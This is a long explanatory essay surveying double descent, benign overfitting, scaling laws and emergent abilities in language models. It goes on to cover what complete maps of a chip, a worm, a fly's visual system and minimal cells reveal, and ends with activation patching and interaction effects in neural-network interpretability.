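In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the error curve to larger models than textbooks usually show. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of N random wave-shaped functions of the image, and when many sets of weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. As N grew, the error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every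 training image and did no better than guessing on new ones. With more functions, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues also found this pattern, known as double descent, in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in a small neural network trained on 4,000 images. The network's error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 neurons, because it had to fit ten outputs for each image.

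A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Take n examples, each with p independent inputs that follow the same bell curve, and an output that is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. If p is below n − 1, noise in the training data adds p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance to the squared error on new data. If p is above n + 1, and the modeller picks the exact fit with the smallest weights, it adds n/(p − n − 1) times the noise variance. But the small weights also miss a share 1 − n/p of the true signal. For 100 examples:

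| Parameters | Error from noise (multiple of noise variance) | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

With 98 parameters, the model has almost no freedom left after fitting the data, so its weights must take extreme values to fit the noise. With 10,000, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the effect of the noise thinly across all the parameters. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten data points. When they fitted the points with 40 random functions, the weights had a total size of about 695 and the curve swung wildly between the points. With 4,000 functions, the total size fell to about 159 and the curve was much smoother.

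*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in modern networks, both as the networks grow and as they train for longer. It also reports cases where more data made predictions worse. This can happen in the linear model too. With 110 parameters, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85 to 11, because it brings the model closer to the peak.

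*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a hypothesis based on effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The hypothesis is that raising this number improves predictions when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may help or hurt when the two are close. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that wrong labels in the training data raise the peak in prediction error that can occur when the two numbers are close.

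But double descent is probably not why large language models work. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes, perhaps because common training practices such as stopping early suppress it. Many of these models also have plenty of data for their size. According to Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlike Dyson's theory, a model with ten tokens for every parameter does not have too many parameters for its data.

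### When overfitting does no harm

The second descent in the table above isn't useful, because by the time the noise has disappeared from the predictions, the signal has too. A perfect fit is harmless only if the model can fit the noise in a way that has little effect on new predictions.

Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, and there are four examples, each off by 1: x is −2, −1, 1 and 2, and y is −5, −1, 3 and 3. Every example also has its own tag, an irrelevant input like a serial number. The model predicts

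y = ax + tb

where t is the size of the tag input and b is the weight for that particular tag. Many choices of weights fit all four examples exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares has

a = Σxy / (Σx² + t²) = 20/(10 + t²)

If t is 0.3, a is 1.98. The four tag weights account for the noise, and the model fits every example perfectly. A new case has a new tag, whose weight is still zero, so for x = 3 the model predicts 5.95, while the true answer is 6.

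This can go wrong in two ways. First, if only four tags exist, every new case reuses one, and its prediction includes the error of about 1 from an earlier example. With 4,000 tags, only one new case in a thousand reuses an earlier tag. Second, if the tags are large, say t = 10, then a falls to 0.18 and the model predicts 0.55 for x = 3, because it has memorised the examples instead of learning the rule.

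Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version. Under their conditions, the harm from noise is the noise variance times

k/n + n/R

up to a constant factor. Here k is the number of important directions in the data, n is the number of examples, and R is the effective number of unimportant directions, which is just their count if they all vary equally. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and a million equal unimportant ones, the sum is 0.011. The unimportant directions must greatly outnumber the examples, like the 4,000 tags, but the total variation in the data must be small compared with n, or the model loses the signal. So in this setting, overfitting is harmless only if the model has far more parameters than examples.

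Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, and overfitting in these networks can be harmful. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, which makes predictions clearly worse but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where the model fits the training data but is wrong everywhere else.

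### Why the raw count misleads

The computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks none of this is special to neural networks. His example is a polynomial with a larger penalty on terms with higher powers of x. If the data lie on a straight line, even a penalised polynomial of degree 150 will come out close to a straight line, although it could also fit pure noise. In his tests, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15, for every amount of data he tried. The preferences built into a model and its training determine which fit it learns from the range that its number of parameters allows.

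One can measure complexity by how far the trained model compresses. Leaving out a small term, a standard bound that Wilson uses is

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where C is the size in bits of the compressed model, using a method fixed in advance, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples will, with 95 per cent confidence, have a test error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. It makes no difference whether it had a thousand parameters or a billion before compression. The guarantee does require new data from the same source as the old.

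Experiments also suggest that networks use far less freedom than their parameters give them. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort small photographs into ten classes. The networks had between 0.3 million and 44 million parameters and differed in design, starting weights and training method. The researchers saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models. They treated each model's predictions on all 50,000 training images as a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the pattern of distances between these points, and 50 captured 98 per cent. A large network followed much the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but faster.

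As with sloppy models, a few combinations account for most of the behaviour. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this is because the task itself has few important dimensions, not because the networks lack flexibility. The small remainder still matters, since the typical error rate on new images ranged from about 10 per cent for the largest network to 40 per cent for a design with 3.8 million parameters. Design mattered more than size, as a network with only 0.3 million parameters had an error rate of 18 per cent.

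### Scaling laws

How well a network predicts data is a separate question from how well people can predict the network. A network could forecast the next day's weather very accurately without its designers knowing beforehand how accurate it would be or on which days it would fail.

For language models, people can predict one thing quite well. These models learn by guessing the next token in a text, and their error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it with the formula

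L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Both exponents are roughly 0.3, so multiplying N by ten about halves the second term, and multiplying D by ten about halves the third. Suppose the three terms are 1.7, 0.1 and 0.2, for a loss of 2.0. Ten times the parameters would reduce the loss to 1.95, and ten times the data as well would reduce it to 1.85. The typical p would then rise from 13.5 per cent to 15.7 per cent, for a hundredfold increase in computing.

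The formula has five free constants, which let it fit many different curves, so a good fit to existing models is a weak test. A harder test is to fit the constants on small models and then forecast the loss of larger ones. Simon and colleagues report that, within a family of similar designs, loss follows predictable power laws in size, data and computing, and developers use these laws to decide how to divide their computing budgets. No one yet knows why these laws hold. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in the data and the way skills are distributed within a task, but none can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

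### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even when loss falls smoothly as models grow, performance on a particular task may improve abruptly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have and small ones lack, and which could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the much-cited example of three-digit addition, on which accuracy was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

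Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. An addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If answers have three digits and the model gets each one right independently, those scores correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. Accuracy per digit then rises gradually, by 22 points when the model roughly doubles in size and by 50 points over the next thirteenfold increase.

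But scoring does not explain everything. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. They repeated the training hundreds of times at each network size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size.

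This can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose 30 per cent of networks learn a skill at one size and 70 per cent at the next, and each network scores either 0 or 100. The average score rises from 30 to 70. Someone who trains one network at each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing the score rise from 0 to 100, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing it fall from 100 to 0. Developers rarely train more than one large model of each size because doing so is expensive.

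Zhao and colleagues found something similar in language models with 0.5 billion parameters. They scrambled part of the last layer in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned the answer format. At 10 per cent the versions split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them gave usable answers. A model three times as large learned the format reliably from the 10 per cent mixture. Retraining a scrambled layer takes less computation than training from scratch but only approximates it, so it's hard to know how much of this variation full training runs would show.

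In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All twenty models in the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned the task did so abruptly and at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

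The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens feed into each prediction. The researchers took the 16 attention patterns with the largest effects from just after the jump and copied them into the version of the model saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of the task. This shows that those patterns were enough, but not that all 16 were needed. The models were small and the tasks simple, but the jump is unlikely to be an artefact of scoring.

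A network's loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly, as long as there are many skills. If it learns 10,000 skills, each at an independent random time, the share it has learned at any moment will typically be within half a percentage point of the expected share. A town's electricity demand is steady for the same reason, even though each household's use is not.

### What should count as emergence?

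Krakauer and colleagues think both sides of this dispute have misused the word "emergence". They say it requires coarse-graining, so that a few new variables inside the network explain and predict its behaviour and the individual weights no longer matter. Surprise and suddenness have little to do with it. Fluids meet the coarse-graining requirement without any sudden change. A computer program may do nothing until someone adds the last line, but its sudden success is not emergence. Double descent by itself is not emergence either, since ordinary linear regression also shows it.

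Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In a gas or a crystal, many identical parts follow simple rules, and any complicated structure comes from their interactions. A language model takes in an enormous amount of structure from human text, and training adjusts each weight individually, so training may have built a new ability piece by piece. To show otherwise, researchers have to examine the inside of the model. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board, but they note that later work described this picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

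This definition is stricter than Wei's and, as Krakauer and colleagues argue, closer to what Anderson meant. Its drawback is that test scores can neither establish emergence nor rule it out. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are a candidate because they are internal and affect the behaviour, but nobody has shown that they make the rest of the network's details irrelevant.

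### A theory of averages

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about finding laws for the whole network. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would describe training through aggregate quantities, much as physics describes a gas through its pressure and temperature. Researchers can record every weight at every step of training and easily repeat the experiment, which is possible with few other complex systems.

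One example is the learning rate η, which sets how far the weights move at each step of training. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the distance shrinks only if s is below 2/η. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature climbs to about 2/η and stays near that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200 in networks of quite different designs. Scaling rules derived from theory also let engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.

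Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by saying that successful deep learning is recent and has supplied many new regularities to explain. Another objection is that language models are too complicated, and they reply that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole. Both replies are reasonable, but they support the search for a theory more than they support the paper's confident title. They say a decisive test would be to predict the exponents of the scaling laws from first principles, which nobody can yet do across realistic settings. Krakauer's distinction is another reason for caution, because a gas has nothing like a model's billions of individually trained weights.

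Simon and colleagues accept that even a complete theory of this kind would leave a lot out. They compare such a theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

A model's average loss can hide large changes in how it handles rare cases. Suppose one token in a million in the test text depends on knowing a particular fact, and a model that learns the fact raises its probability for that token from 1 to 90 per cent. Its average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000045. No scaling law could detect that difference in a loss of 2.0. The same would be true if the rare token were the first word of a dangerous instruction. Two models can have the same loss to four decimal places and respond to a request for that instruction in opposite ways. To tell them apart, a developer has to test their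 responses to that request or examine their internals.

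## What happened when scientists mapped every part of a system?

A system may be hard to explain even when nothing inside it is hidden. Scientists have complete or nearly complete maps of a computer chip, a worm's nervous system, part of a fly's brain and the genes of a few very small bacteria. They have used these maps to find out how much of a whole system they can predict or explain from a full list of its parts.

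### A chip with every transistor mapped

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a system that engineers already understand, the processor in the Atari game console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. A simulation based on this map can run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as if it were an animal whose three behaviours were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn.

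One method was to remove one transistor at a time and see which games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for some games but not others. A few seemed to be "Donkey Kong transistors", because removing one stopped only Donkey Kong.

This conclusion would be wrong, because no transistor on the chip is specific to one game. Each helps perform a simple operation such as adding two numbers. Suppose a transistor handles the carry in binary addition. Without it, the chip still gets 4 + 2 right, because 100 + 010 involves no carry, but it gives 6 for 5 + 3. If only Donkey Kong uses a carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might use one too, and the transistor would then no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong. Removals that seemed harmless are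 just as easy to misread, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, and a transistor that seemed useless might matter a minute later.

Other methods gave results that looked much like published findings about brains. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though none of the examples the researchers showed had a direct role in setting that brightness. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together, because weak correlations add up across the group.

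The researchers also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves forecasts of another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

An engineer explains the chip in levels. A few transistors make a logic gate, a few gates make an adder for single digits, and several of these adders make an adder for whole numbers. The chip fetches an instruction, sends the right numbers to the right unit, stores the result and repeats. None of the methods produced this explanation, which hardly mentions individual transistors.

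Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone may not enable neuroscientists to understand the brain. They acknowledge that brains differ greatly from chips, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game. They also suggest that someone who knew about binary numbers could look for an adder and perhaps find one. The wiring and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to simulate the chip perfectly, and the engineers' explanation is itself reductionist, so the study doesn't count against reductionist analysis in general. The methods they tested lacked a way to group transistors into units that do something recognisable.

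### The worm's wiring and its signals

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and by 1986 biologists had mapped most of the connections between them from electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the nerve cord along the worm's belly remained a major gap, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. The paper describes the wiring as probably necessary for understanding how a nervous system works, but perhaps not sufficient.

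In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

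In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and left many pairs undecided. Signals often seemed to travel through intermediate neurons, so counting the synapses between two neurons was not a fair way to predict the response. The researchers therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring, estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing.

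The simulation was right about some broad patterns. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average response (R² below zero), even after the researchers rescaled them to fit as well as possible.

Wrong connection strengths could have explained the mismatch, so the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only connections on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor, so some of the mismatch probably had causes outside the wiring. Neurons also release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they do not touch. In 18 mutant worms in which much of this signalling is defective, the measurements agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. One neuron, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through a synapse, but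 it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, provides a separate map of peptide signalling.

Some of the mismatch may also be noise. The researchers measured some pairs only once, and the same stimulus could produce responses of different sizes or opposite signs. The worms were immobilised and less active than ordinary ones. Still, the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, so they contained information that the wiring lacked.

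In Broad's terms, biologists had a nearly complete list of parts but knew only some of the relations between them. Modellers have since worked on smaller parts of the problem. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settle at higher activity than its reversal neurons, which agrees with an earlier finding that the worm's network favours forward movement.

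### Predicting the fly's visual system

Wiring was much more useful in the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They had the wiring but no measurements of how strongly a single synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds.

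The fly's visual system made this problem smaller because it consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, each receiving light from one part of the scene. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that ten synapses between two types have twice the effect of five. These assumptions left 734 free parameters, compared with more than a million without the wiring.

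The researchers set the network's 734 parameters by training it to estimate motion in video clips, a task the real circuit is thought to perform. They used no recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the findings of 26 earlier studies. One comparison was whether each cell type responds more when light gets brighter or dimmer. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32 types with a known preference, and the single best model was correct for 30.

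To find out where this accuracy came from, the researchers removed some of the information and repeated the comparison.

| What the model had | Prefers brighter or dimmer? | Responds to direction of movement? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, other parameters random | Good | Poor | Poor |
| The task and signed connections between individual neurons, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
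| The task and only which types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Training therefore contributed little to the perfect score on brightness. A likely reason is that a neuron passes on its preference to neurons it excites and the opposite preference to neurons it inhibits, so a neuron's preference depends largely on which connections along the path excite and which inhibit. Direction is a better test of the whole method because predicting it required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

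Even then, performance on the task only narrowly identified the right answer. A type of neuron called T4c responds to upward movement in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward movement, preferred downward movement or had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297, but the downward group's was only 0.4 per cent higher, at 5.316. Models with opposite mechanisms could perform the task almost equally well, just as lobster circuits with different parameters produce the same rhythm. One measurement of T4c in a living fly would rule out the wrong groups and also reveal the preferences of two types of neuron that feed into it.

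The model also yielded a short explanation of how T4 neurons detect the direction of motion. Each neuron receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from one side. If an edge reaches the centre first, the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. If the edge reaches that side first, the inhibition starts before the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments on flies had already found this mechanism.

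Lappalainen and colleagues had good reason to choose motion, because they could check the model's answers against many existing studies. But those results were already known, so a stronger test will come from the model's predictions for cell types whose preferences nobody has measured. The model got at least one well-studied type, Tm4, wrong in some tests. It also leaves out electrical synapses and the drifting molecules that matter in the worm, and it covers only one of the many things a fly does with its eyes.

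Real neurons connect to few others, and the researchers ran a separate simulation to test whether this makes their activity easier to predict. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from only its task and which neurons were connected. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when neurons had 10 per cent of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do the same task, so training is more likely to find the one the original network uses. When the researchers also had rough measurements of connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

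Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, uses wiring alone to predict that six types of fly neuron belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, which experiments can test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) models the whole fly brain from its wiring alone and finds that the modeled activity is best described in terms of small, largely independent groups of neurons. Stimulating one group in the model has little effect outside that group. If the model is right, the fly brain is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but the model still needs to be tested by stimulating neurons in real flies, as Randi and colleagues did in worms.

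### Simulating a whole cell

In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first model of a complete cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023), they took 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications, and their code was nearly 3,000 pages long.

They divided the cell into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* (2015) explains that they modelled each process separately over short periods and joined the results through 16 shared groups of state variables, including the number of each type of molecule. This applies Simon's approach to time. It works if the processes hardly affect one another within a one-second step.

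*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* (2022) reports that 128 simulated cells matched experiments in doubling time, composition and gene activity. The model also accurately predicted the flow of material through the cell's central chemistry. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* (2021) is more critical and points out that some of the equations were empirical rather than derived from mechanisms, and that nobody knows what many of the genes do.

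It is also hard to tell which of the 1,900 parameters are wrong. Simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core, so changing each parameter once and simulating a single cell each time would take one core more than five years. Even that would not be enough, because simulated cells differ randomly and each change needs more than one simulation. The DREAM8 organisers made this problem a public competition, in which entrants had to recover the parameters of a modified version of the model.

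The latest simulations use JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers made by cutting a larger genome down to fewer than 500 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) follows the cell's molecules through space and time from one division to the next. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days and that the average simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched measurements of how long RNA molecules last and of the number of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

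These matches are impressive, but not all of them are independent predictions. The researchers used images of real cells to constrain the growth of the simulated ones, and they repeatedly refined the model against experiments. The time it takes to copy the DNA comes largely from an assumed copying speed of 100 base pairs per second. Two copying machines move in opposite directions around a circular chromosome of 543,000 base pairs. At that speed they finish in about 45 minutes, which is the copying time in the simulation.

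The model also got an important step right for the wrong reason. Before a cell divides, its two chromosomes have to move apart. The simulated chromosomes did so only because the modellers added a "fictitious force" with no counterpart in the cell, as Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) explain in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*. The simulated DNA also bunched up, while images of real cells show it spread throughout the interior. The model's doubling time was still almost exactly right, so its accuracy was poor evidence about this part of the model.

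In their follow-up, Maytin and colleagues removed the force and relied on protein complexes that pull DNA into loops. They estimated the share of the chromosome in loops as

loop coverage = N × v × τ / L

where N is the number of complexes, v is the speed at which each one pulls in DNA, τ is how long it stays attached and L is the length of the chromosome. Chromosomes generally separated when this number was above 1. There were two exceptions among the combinations they tried, one that separated at 0.92 and one that failed to at 1.29.

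So the chromosomes can separate without the force, but this model needed a different adjustment. To stop the DNA from bunching up, the researchers repeatedly swelled the simulated strands to three times their normal width. They argue that this makes up for movements too slow to simulate, but accept that it may instead make up for missing physics, such as electrical repulsion between strands. They also replaced the cell's chemistry with simple growth curves. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) makes a related criticism of two earlier models. These placed the ribosomes first and then threaded the DNA through the remaining space, so the DNA was bound to look spread out. They also left out electrical forces and most of the cell's proteins.

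Knowledge of the parts themselves is also incomplete. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* describes a close relative of JCVI-syn3A with 438 proteins, nearly all of them essential, and reports that about 15 per cent of its genes have unknown functions. Modellers can count the copies of a protein whose function is unknown, but they cannot include what it does. In January 2026, *Assembly of macromolecular complexes in the whole cell model* added the assembly of 21 kinds of molecular machine to an earlier model of JCVI-syn3A, using a range of values for some of the rates.

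A stricter test of these models would be to simulate a change to the cell, such as different food or a weakened gene, and publish the result before doing the experiment. Maytin and colleagues do something similar by predicting which stretches of DNA will touch at each stage of the cell cycle.

### What did the successful models have?

The fly and cell models both used facts about the whole system as well as its parts. The model of the fly had to detect motion, and the simulated cell had to grow like a real one. The worm simulation had no such requirement, so nothing corrected its assumptions about connection strengths and timing. Even when researchers fit it to measurements, it lacked some of the worm's signals.

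Knowing which parts to group together also mattered. Lappalainen and colleagues could describe thousands of neurons with a few numbers because neurons of the same type behave alike. When they merged the types into three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became as poor as those from random parameters. The biologists who simulated cells also started with processes that decades of experiments had already separated. Jonas and Kording had to find the groups in the chip from its activity, and their methods mostly failed.

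The successful models were also tested on easier questions. Whether a cell prefers light or dark has two possible answers, and a doubling time is a single average. Randi and colleagues' test required predicting the size of the response in every pair of neurons. A worm model might look much better if it only had to predict which of two behaviours a neuron favours, and a fly model might look worse if it had to predict the exact response of every neuron to every other.

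### Does the cortex need a different kind of understanding?

Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist at Harvard, began his career with successes like those in the fly. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, October 2026), he recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both, he could follow signals from one group of neurons to the next and break a complicated computation into simpler steps. He then turned to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found that many complex behaviours were hard to break down this way. He argues that explaining them will take new approaches and perhaps a new idea of what counts as understanding. Researchers may have to accept the complexity of a widely distributed system instead of trying to divide it into parts.

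His own research illustrates the difficulty. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Teacher and performer* (2026) describes his work on rats that learn a task similar to playing the piano. He has called the motor cortex a teacher. He studies how the brain switches between two circuits that can solve the same problem, one in the cortex and one below it. If the lower circuit can take over after training, removing the cortex would affect a beginner and an expert differently, and testing only one of them would not show what the cortex does. *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* (The Transmitter) reports a related view from Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter of Trinity College Dublin, who want causal explanation in neuroscience to include more than mechanisms.

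Defenders of mechanistic explanation can reply that nobody has tested it fairly yet. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026) proposes mapping the molecules, wiring and activity of entire brains, starting with the worm's, and building models from the results. This would address the main fault that Randi and colleagues found, since a map of molecules could include the signals that bypass synapses. It does less to answer Jonas and Kording, who had a perfect map and a perfect simulation but could not explain the system with the usual methods. Some small artificial neural networks also remain unexplained, although every weight is known.

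The fly study is a better reply. Its network of 45,669 neurons is too large for anyone to follow, but the researchers analyzed the parts of the fitted model and found a mechanism they could describe in a few sentences. Researchers might be able to do the same with an accurate model of the cortex, if the cortex works through steps that someone can describe separately, as the retina does. Having such a model would be a good way to find out whether it does.

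Neuroscientists could have a useful model of the brain without a short explanation of how it works. Suppose a simulation correctly predicted which neurons a surgeon should silence to stop a patient's seizures, even for patients whose data weren't used to build it. The surgeon could rely on it for that purpose without knowing why those neurons matter. But the surgeon would have trouble judging whether to trust it for a patient with an unusual brain, because nobody would know which features of the earlier patients its predictions depended on.

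## Do the effects of a neural network's components add up?

Researchers can easily silence one component of an artificial neural network, restore the network to exactly its earlier state and then silence another, which neuroscientists can rarely do with neurons in a brain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the network's internal components and their connections to try to explain what it has learned. They often score components one at a time and then build an explanation from those with the highest scores. This works well if the components' effects add up, but it can go badly wrong if they interact.

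### Removing and swapping components

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Information can therefore bypass any component.

The simplest way to test a component is to ablate it, which means replacing its output, for example with zero or with its average over many inputs. Real inputs may never produce these values. Activation patching avoids this problem by using the component's output on another input.

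Suppose the model has to continue "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is "Ann", and a researcher can measure performance by the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Tom". A second prompt, with three unrelated names and no repetition, gives the model no reason to prefer either. Researchers call these the clean and corrupted prompts. They can patch in two directions:

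- Run the corrupted prompt, but give one component its clean value. The improvement is the restoring effect.
- Run the clean prompt, but give one component its corrupted value. The loss is the removal effect.

Many researchers have treated both as measures of how much the component contributes. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they measure different things:

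removal effect = restoring effect + interaction

In the paper's terms, the natural indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction is calculated with the same four-reading formula as for the taps, with the component as one part and everything that bypasses it as the other.

### Why the two effects differ

Suppose a component and the rest of the network each add 1 to the running total on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The effects then depend on what later layers do with the total:

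| What later layers do | Restoring effect | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the total on unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Level off at 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Respond only to the amount above 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The component looks useless in the removal test if the later layers' output levels off, because the rest of the network is enough by itself. It also looks useless in the restoring test if those layers respond only above a threshold, because it has no effect without the rest.

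The interaction is zero whenever the later layers respond in a straight line. For curved responses, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that its size is at most

(change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature of the later layers)

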